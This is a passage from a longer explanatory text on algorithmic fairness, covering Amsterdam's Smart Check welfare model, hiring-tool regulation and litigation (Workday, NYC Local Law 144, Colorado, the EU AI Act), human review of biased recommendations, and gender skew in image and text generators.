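In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share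 of which would find real problems, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the stated purpose of Smart Check was to keep people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back. The city expected Smart Check to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

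Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so staff could see what raised a score. Smart Check marked applications that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

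The designers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

### The choice of measure

The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, because unnecessary investigations harm people and it wanted no group to bear more of that harm than another. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

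The false positive share is also more practical, because an organisation can calculate it by investigating only the people the model flags. The false positive rate requires knowing, in addition, which of the others the model was right not to flag.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) includes a decision tree that leads to the same measure, but only if the user answers yes to "Do you trust the labels?" If the user answers no, the tree leads to counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a decision would change if the person had a different protected attribute. The city accepted that its labels were partly subjective, so its own tree gave it a reason to doubt the first measure.

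### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also checked which applicants its caseworkers had wrongly flagged, which few organisations do before they introduce a model.

Besides the bias against non-Dutch applicants described earlier, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Caseworkers wrongly flagged people with a Western nationality more often. To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, but it did not correct for any other characteristic.

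| | Nationality with more wrong flags | Sex with more wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, first test | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | No correction made |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Reweighting also nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened other gaps. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this difference grew. So did the difference in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. A more accurate model might have avoided it, but reweighting gives a model no new information, so a trade-off was likely here.

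In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to its official public description, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still included this claim in September 2025, although it listed the system as out of use.

### The 2023 pilot

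The city then piloted Smart Check, which scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports gives the pilot's dates as June to August 2023, while Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives April to August. An employee checked each flag before anyone began a full investigation, and another employee made the final decision.

The biases returned in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. Smart Check also led to more investigations than the old process and was barely better at finding applications that needed one.

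Accounts of the result conflict. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is easier to check because it published the underlying counts, though those also came from the city. The two accounts may also have used different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no human results from the same period to compare it with, but Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications.

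In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Why the bias changed direction

The threshold was probably too low. A model trained on data in which half the cases are positive gives scores that are too high for a population in which far fewer are. If 7% of live applications had needed investigation, and nothing else had differed from the training data, an application scoring 0.56 would have had only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. Lighthouse Reports found many more false positives relative to false negatives in the pilot, which fits this explanation. Raising the threshold would have reduced investigations, but the low threshold does not by itself explain why the bias reversed.

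A lower base rate doesn't easily explain the reversal either. The false positive share depends on the base rate p and the false positive rate FPR:

false positive share = (1 − p) × FPR

In the earlier data, about 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. Wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in each group therefore required a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates stay the same but almost nobody in either group needs an investigation, the model will wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often instead. A change in base rates alone could explain that result only if problems were far more common among non-Dutch applicants, for example 30% against 7%.

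Other kinds of distribution shift remain possible. Caseworkers had selected the people in the training data, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. An input that correlated with nationality among the people investigated may have correlated with it less among all applicants, in which case the reweighting would have overcorrected. But the bias by sex also reversed, although the city had not corrected for sex. Running the original model on the pilot applications would show how much of the change came from the reweighting and how much from the new applicants.

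Chance could also account for some of it. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, roughly the level in the earlier data. A gap of 22% would mean it wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women. If the model had no bias by sex, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. Lighthouse Reports compared eight demographic splits, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance. The published counts allow a proper test of this for each split.

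The hardest problem is that the labels depend on employees' judgements. A false positive is an application that the model flags but an employee judges not to need investigation. If employees judge non-Dutch applicants more harshly, they will confirm more of the flags against them, and the model's mistakes will seem to fall mainly on Dutch applicants. This would also fit the caseworkers' own figures, but so would a real bias against Dutch nationals. The counts can't separate the two explanations because they include only the final judgement on each application. To tell them apart, the city would need several employees to judge the same applications independently, preferably without seeing the applicant's name or nationality.

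Lighthouse Reports acknowledges further problems with the data. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent the city their tests and received only totals. They had to trust these totals but saw no sign of manipulation. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. The city's new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

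### The case against building it

People whom Smart Check would score objected to it long before the pilot. In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. The designers responded to their criticism by using fewer inputs and dropping age, but in March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop. It argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate. It also objected to the lack of democratic control. According to Pulitzer Center, city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

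Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, argued that no technical correction could make the system acceptable. Reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off, and correcting for that might leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. Kearns and colleagues had described this problem of combined groups, and a pilot of 1,600 people is far too small to check many combinations. De Zwart also questioned whether a city should judge people by the past behaviour of others, and asked why it didn't build a model to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

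Officials answered that the city had taken a scientific approach and was prepared to stop if the results were bad. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have approved the project because of emotion and fear of another scandal. In October 2023, a month before the project ended, the city told its audit office that it was aware of the risk of bias but considered a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary (City of Amsterdam, 2023).

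De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing. In the example above, detecting a real gap of 22% with 80% reliability would take about 2,000 people of each sex, and a year at the pilot's pace would probably have supplied that many. But the extra applicants would have faced real investigations while the city was still testing the system. More data also would not have resolved the doubt about the labels or the objection that the system was disproportionate. Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, and no test on a sample could have made it certain.

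### Back to the caseworkers

The city went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back was also a decision, and that many of de Zwart's objections apply to caseworkers too. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this. Critics like her saw this as a reason to reform the welfare system rather than automate part of it.

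A 2024 draft letter from the City of Amsterdam to the city council lists safeguards against caseworkers' bias. A second person checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The city also doesn't ask applicants about their religion or origin, though this makes some kinds of bias harder to measure, as it did at St George's. The letter reports 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023, and only four since 2020 whose description mentions discrimination. Applicants rarely know how caseworkers treated anyone else, so complaints are a poor measure of bias in screening. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

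## From 2021: duties on organisations, audits and human review

Amsterdam could stop Smart Check because an alderman had the authority to do so and the pilot had produced figures to judge it by. No training method provides that authority or those figures. From 2021, lawmakers in New York City, Colorado and the European Union adopted rules for organisations that build, sell or use learned models. Most of the evidence on these rules concerns compliance, such as how many employers published an audit. Evidence that a rule changed who gets selected is much rarer.

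### Where an employer loses control to a vendor

Suppose an employer builds its own model for ranking CVs. It can then make a series of decisions that no algorithm can make for it:

1. It decides whether to use a model at all, after checking how recruiters do without one.
2. It names a manager who owns the bound, for example a selection ratio of at least 0.8, and who can block the launch if the model fails.
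3. It chooses the outcome to predict, and records applicants' protected attributes where recruiters can't see them.
4. It measures the ratio regularly, because jobs and applicants change.
5. It lets rejected applicants correct errors and ask a person to reconsider.
6. It decides in advance what would make it switch the model off, and keeps enough recruiters to hire without it.

If the employer buys the model instead, it keeps some of this control and loses the rest:

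| Decision | What the employer still controls | What the vendor controls |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a model | Buying it and switching it on | Which features come with the recruiting software |
| The bound | The limit for its own hiring | Any retraining needed to meet it |
| Data | Its own applicants' records | The training data and the predicted outcome |
| Monitoring | Its own selection rates | When and how the model changes |
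| Appeal | The final decision | The explanation of a low score |
| Shutdown | Its own use | Use by every other customer |

The employer can recover part of what is lost through a contract that gives it test results by group, warning before each update, access for an outside auditor and the right to leave if the model breaks the bound. Without such terms, the employer depends on the vendor's assurances. *Invisible Filters* (2025) cites a 2020 review of commercial hiring algorithms by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that vendors often defined bias vaguely or inconsistently and gave no evidence for their claims to have reduced it.

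Even an honest test by the vendor may not describe the employer's own hiring. Suppose the vendor pools the results of all its customers:

| | Applicants per group | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 1,000 | 500 | 380 | 0.76 |
| Other customers | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,230 | 0.94 |
| All customers | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,610 | 0.92 |

The vendor can truthfully report a ratio of 0.92 while this employer fails the four-fifths rule, and only the employer's own records would show the failure.

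### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing who is legally responsible for a model bought from a vendor. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage job applications. Mobley and three later plaintiffs allege that its screening tools disadvantage applicants because of race, age, disability or sex. Workday says the claims are false. It told Reuters that its tools assess only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

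No court has found that the tools discriminate. So far, courts have ruled on which claims may continue and what evidence each side must hand over. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled on the latest version of the complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe four decisions:

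| Claim | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Workday broke California's employment discrimination law | May continue |
| Its tools screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as medical leave | May continue |
| Its tools discriminate against Asian American applicants | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it |
| Workday is liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff | Struck out for the same reason |

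The first ruling matters most for vendors. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on that of its customers. Lin held that under California law a company acting for an employer is directly liable for its own part in hiring. The law can also cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

Lin has given preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join, and Workday has speculated that the group could number in the hundreds of millions, according to People of Color in Tech (2026). In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal law on age discrimination does not protect job applicants, HR Dive reports. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026).

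An earlier order shows how hard it is for outsiders to measure the model's effect. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant data, and that a magistrate judge refused both requests on 29 May 2026. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data to give legal advice. The applicant data belonged to the customers, and Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. Some customers the plaintiffs had approached told them to ask Workday.

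The plaintiffs obtained Workday's reports to the government on the make-up of its workforce, because the company uses the same tools for its own hiring. These reports may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they cannot show how applicants fared at thousands of other employers.

Privilege has a reasonable purpose, since companies might test less if every bad result became evidence against them. But it also lets a company advertise its testing while keeping the results secret. The magistrate judge held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning in a fact sheet that the tests existed. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise employers to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction.

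### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. They must also tell candidates about the tool and post a summary of the audit on their website. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

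The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule, for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied and may continue to use the tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require an employer that finds a disparity to act on it, and that it lets employers decide whether it covers them.

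Many tools give applicants a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, a company that audits such tools.

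An example shows why the median is a poor place to look. An employer scores 1,000 people from each group and interviews the best 100:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Among the best 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |

The published ratio would be perfect, even though applicants from A would be four times as likely to get an interview. An auditor who used the employer's actual cut-off would find the gap.

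According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool, the whole decision process around it or some part of that process. A fair tool can therefore pass even if recruiters reject the women it recommends. The rules don't require auditors to test for bias by age or disability, two of the grounds in the Workday case. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list the range of groups and the reliability of the data among the problems they met when they built auditing software for the law.

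### How many employers complied

Few employers have published audits. In a study reported in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues at Cornell University and other institutions had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a separate count by Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

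These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit that an outsider can find may not use such tools, or may have decided that its tools fall outside the definition, and the outsider can't tell which explanation is right. The published ratios are probably also better than typical, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

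In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff phoned test complaints in to the city's information line, and most of the calls never reached the department responsible, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They also report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

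The department had also checked 32 companies and found little non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the publication of results. Researchers had listed all 32 companies because they had published audits. The comparison shows that the city's checks missed problems at employers that had made some effort to comply, but it doesn't estimate how common problems were at employers that published no audits.

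The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. This is a serious omission, because complaints are as unreliable a sign of bias here as they were in Amsterdam.

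None of these findings show whether hiring became fairer. Meta's court-supervised advertising targets at least combined a numerical limit with regular measurements. Local Law 144 requires a new audit each year, so researchers could in principle track a tool's ratios over time and compare them with its ratios in other cities. But with so few published audits, researchers could conclude little about employers in general.

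### The US dispute over disparate impact

The impact ratio has legal force mainly through the doctrine of disparate impact, which the federal government now opposes. In April 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and requires agencies to give such cases low priority. The plan to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule follows this policy.

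The order mainly argues that the doctrine causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. If a gap between groups is enough to bring a lawsuit, a cautious employer will balance its hiring by race, and some applicants will lose a job because of their race. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that this can happen. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the candidates who had passed.

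Defenders of the doctrine answer that a gap only begins the inquiry, because an employer can justify a requirement that predicts job performance, as *Griggs* allowed in 1971. They also argue that a ban on intentional discrimination alone would not cover most harm from learned models, because nobody intends it. Investigators of a model with thousands of inputs may find no rule as plain as the deductions for foreign names at St George's.

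The critics' objection is strongest when an employer changes individual results after seeing who would win, and weaker when it compares several models before using any, picks one that predicts equally well with a smaller gap, and applies it to everyone. In *Ricci*, the court said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. An employer worried about both kinds of lawsuit therefore has good reason to test its models before launch.

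An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, as those suing Workday are doing, but they now have to find and pay for evidence that a federal agency might have demanded.

Several states have extended their own rules. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to the National Law Review (2026). The same article describes Connecticut's SB5, a broad AI law. The Illinois ban covers AI that has the effect of discriminating, so a worker need not prove intent, and it forbids using postcodes as a proxy. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have treated an employer's bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence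 in a discrimination case, so an employer that wants credit for its tests will probably have to reveal them.

### Colorado's retreat from a duty to prevent bias

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, before the law had taken effect, the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty of reasonable care, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains.

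The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions on jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits, but not advertising. An employer will have these main duties:

- It must tell applicants before it uses such a tool.
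- If it rejects someone, it must explain the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days.
- On request, it must tell the person how to correct inaccurate personal data, though not scores or predictions.
- On request, it must also offer "meaningful human review" to the extent that this is commercially reasonable.

The reviewer needs training, the authority to overturn the decision, access to the main evidence and enough information to understand the tool's main factors. The definition also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output".

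Several provisions deal with the loss of control to vendors. A vendor must describe its tool's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and must report changes likely to affect the tool's results. If a court finds discrimination under the state's existing laws, it divides the fault between vendor and employer according to what each did. Neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own conduct, except a vendor whose customer used the tool in a way the vendor had not intended.

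The law sets no bound on bias and does not require anyone to test for it. Its rights also cover only a person's own case. A rejected applicant can find out that the employer had the wrong employment dates, but will not learn that the tool rejected twice as many women as men. Colorado's existing discrimination laws still apply, but someone has to discover the pattern before using them.

Enforcement will be modest at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct the problem. For the first financial year, the bill provides $46,190, on the assumption that the work will need 0.4 of a full-time post.

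### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for "high-risk" systems, which include models for hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions. As with the Colorado law, organisations don't yet have to meet them. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these uses (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the lateness of technical standards and national arrangements for supervision. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)).

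The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out these duties on data, bias and oversight:

| | Provider, such as a software vendor | Deployer, such as an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data | Make sure that input data under its control is relevant and representative |
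| Bias | Look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them | Monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk |
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign people with the training, authority and support to do so |

The Act sets no numerical limit on differences between groups. A provider must choose a measure and justify it, so it can choose one that fits the harm in each case, or one that is merely convenient. If an employer's contract with the vendor specifies neither the measure nor the limit, both could comply with the Act without either taking responsibility for differences between groups.

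Bias testing requires data that privacy law normally protects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special categories to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this to deployers and to developers of other systems, if the use is strictly necessary. The organisation must meet six conditions:

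1. No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies strong security such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
4. No other party receives or can access the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
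6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

This removes a legal obstacle, but two of the conditions could make the tests harder. If no other party may have access to the data, an employer may be unable to give its records to the vendor, the only company able to retrain the model. And if the employer deletes the data after correcting a bias, it will have to collect new data to find out whether the bias has returned, as it did in Amsterdam. Article 4a also doesn't require deployers, or providers of systems that aren't high-risk, to look for bias.

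The Act also covers upstream suppliers. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on another company's model must have a written agreement with that company on the information and technical access it needs. If a vendor turns an existing general system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation and known failures and allow testing. The original provider is exempt from this second duty if it has clearly stated that customers must not make that change. A vendor that ignores such a statement takes on all the duties with much less information to meet them.

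Nobody can yet say whether these rules reduce bias, since the main ones do not apply yet. The first evidence will probably be technical documents and internal tests, which show what providers did. To find out whether applicants fare better, researchers would need selection rates by group from before and after December 2027, so employers would have to start collecting them soon.

### Do human reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

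Laws and employers rely on human review more than any other safeguard. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. Of these duties, human review also has the most direct evidence on outcomes, because researchers can compare people's choices with and without a model's advice.

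In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control how biased the recommendations were.

| AI recommendation | Participants' choices |
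|---|---|
| None | White and non-white candidates at equal rates |
| No racial preference | White and non-white candidates at equal rates |
| Moderate preference for one group | Followed the AI's preference |
| Severe preference for one group | Chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time |

If equal numbers from two groups apply and reviewers pick from the preferred group 90% of the time, the selection ratio is about 0.11, even though a person made every decision. The participants showed no racial preference of their own in this task, so the bias came from the advice. First taking a test of unconscious associations about race and status made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes, a small effect compared with that of the advice.

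The experiment is strong evidence that people can copy a biased model, because the researchers controlled both the advice and the candidates' qualifications. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens at work, because the candidates were fictitious and the participants did not have to work with the people they chose. Participants also had little reason to suspect the AI when the candidates were equally good, since following it did not mean choosing a worse candidate.

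A field study found that recruiters corrected part of a model's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a model recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look at these recommendations first or skip them and search on their own. The search results hid candidates' names, photographs and sex.

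Kaya and Bogers divided the chance that an available woman was contacted by the chance that an available man was. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to be contacted. For the model alone, they counted its top recommendations for each vacancy as contacts, using the same number of candidates as the recruiter had contacted.

| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| Model alone, all vacancies | 0.699 |
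| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – contacted from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – found in their own search afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the model together produce fairer lists than either alone. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The model's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them, which implies roughly 0.68 for the others. This difference of about 0.03 is most of the 0.041 difference between the two groups of recruiters, so the type of vacancy may explain much of the apparent benefit.

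The comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters looked at the list, the ratio rose from 0.710 for the model's top recommendations to 0.791 for the people they contacted from it, so recruiters reduced the gap but didn't close it. However, the ratio compares women and men across the whole database, not just those qualified for each job, so many vacancies in male-dominated trades would lower it even if every recruiter were fair. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired.

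The two studies differ in what the reviewers could do. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose among candidates while seeing the AI's recommendations. Jobindex recruiters had the whole database and contacted about 23 people per vacancy, so they could add candidates the model had missed. The recruiters' own searches produced the most balanced lists. This suggests that a reviewer who can only approve or reject a model's shortlist is a weaker safeguard than one who can also search for other candidates, although no experiment here tested this directly.

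A better model may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited more from lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was good. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers also cite a study in which people chose from shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. This removed the gender bias in some professions, but it persisted in others where the people choosing had strong preferences. Requiring a balanced shortlist therefore can't guarantee a fair final choice.

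Rules such as Colorado's require a reviewer who does not simply accept the output, but a trained reviewer with full authority could meet every visible requirement and still follow the model 90% of the time. An employer could test the model's influence by hiding its recommendations for a random sample of vacancies and comparing each group's selection rate there with its rate in the remaining vacancies. Random sampling would rule out the type of vacancy as an explanation for any difference, which the Jobindex comparison did not.

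## From 2022: representation in generated images and text

When a user asks an image generator for "a doctor", the model invents a person, and there is no correct answer for who that person should be. Without one, there are no false positives or false negatives, so equalized odds and precision don't apply. A developer can still check whether many images together are representative, as LinkedIn did for ranked lists, but first has to choose a reference population. An employer can use the people who applied as the reference for those its hiring model selects, but an image generator has no applicant pool.

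### Three reference populations for "a doctor"

Images generated for the prompt "doctor" could match the people who now work as doctors, the whole population, or equal shares for every group. For sex in the United States, the choice barely matters, because women make up 46% of doctors in the official workforce figures used in *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). It matters much more for engineers, only 15% of whom are women.

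They can also differ for doctors when the groups are ethnic. Suppose a country has three ethnic groups, and a generator produces 100 images of a doctor. The last column gives half the sum of the differences, the formula used in Meta's settlement.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Distance from the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 images | 62 | 8 | 30 | |
| Working doctors | 65% | 5% | 30% | 3 points |
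| Population | 60% | 25% | 15% | 17 points |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 28.7 points |

With a limit of 10 points, the images pass against working doctors and fail against the other two. A set that matched the population exactly would fail against working doctors by 20 points.

Each reference distribution has a weakness. Workforce shares carry over any past exclusion from the profession, and van der Linden and colleagues treat them as a description, not an ideal. Population shares depend on whether the population is a city, a country or the world. Equal shares depend on the choice of categories, since splitting one of three groups in two lowers every target from 33% to 25%.

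A bound of this kind applies to a set of images rather than to any single one, so testing it takes many images. With 100 images and a true share of 50%, chance can move the measured share by about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 400 images per prompt. The developer also has to test prompts separately, because a generator that always shows engineers as men and nurses as women could reach 50% overall.

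### How a generator exaggerates a skew

Generators sometimes produce a stronger skew than their training data contain. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and LAION, the public collection of captioned web images it learned from. For each occupation they calculated

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

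where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in training images whose captions name the occupation. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but 10% of the generated ones, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. Across 62 occupations it averaged 12.6 points.

Much of this amplification came from the captions. People tend to mention gender when it is unusual. Captions stated it for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male mechanics. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" resembles the captions that leave gender out, and only 10% of the engineers in images with those captions were women. When Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated images only with training images whose captions left gender out and resembled the prompts, amplification fell to 4.4 points.

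The model had therefore mostly learned its data correctly, but when users typed "engineer", still only 10% of the people it generated were women. This also suggests why balancing the number of photographs may not be enough. If every picture of a woman is captioned "female engineer", the plain word "engineer" will still produce men.

A generator can also exaggerate an imbalance by giving its most likely answer every time. If 54% of doctors are men and the model always chooses the more likely sex, all its doctors will be men. Van der Linden and colleagues found this behaviour in text when they had four language models write more than 1.5 million profiles of fictional workers in 41 occupations. For DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender.

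### Changing the data

Filtering training data can change who appears in generated images. Before training DALL·E 2, an image generator released in 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the filters cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. An earlier OpenAI model trained on filtered data produced almost only images of men for the prompt "a ceo". The company suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the filters might also be biased.

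OpenAI corrected this with a form of reweighting. A classifier estimates whether each image is more typical of the original collection or the filtered one, and the image's weight is

weight = P(original | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the original collection, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. But the weighting only undid the effect of the filter. The model trained on unfiltered data had also drawn more men than women as chief executives.

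### Adding words to the prompt

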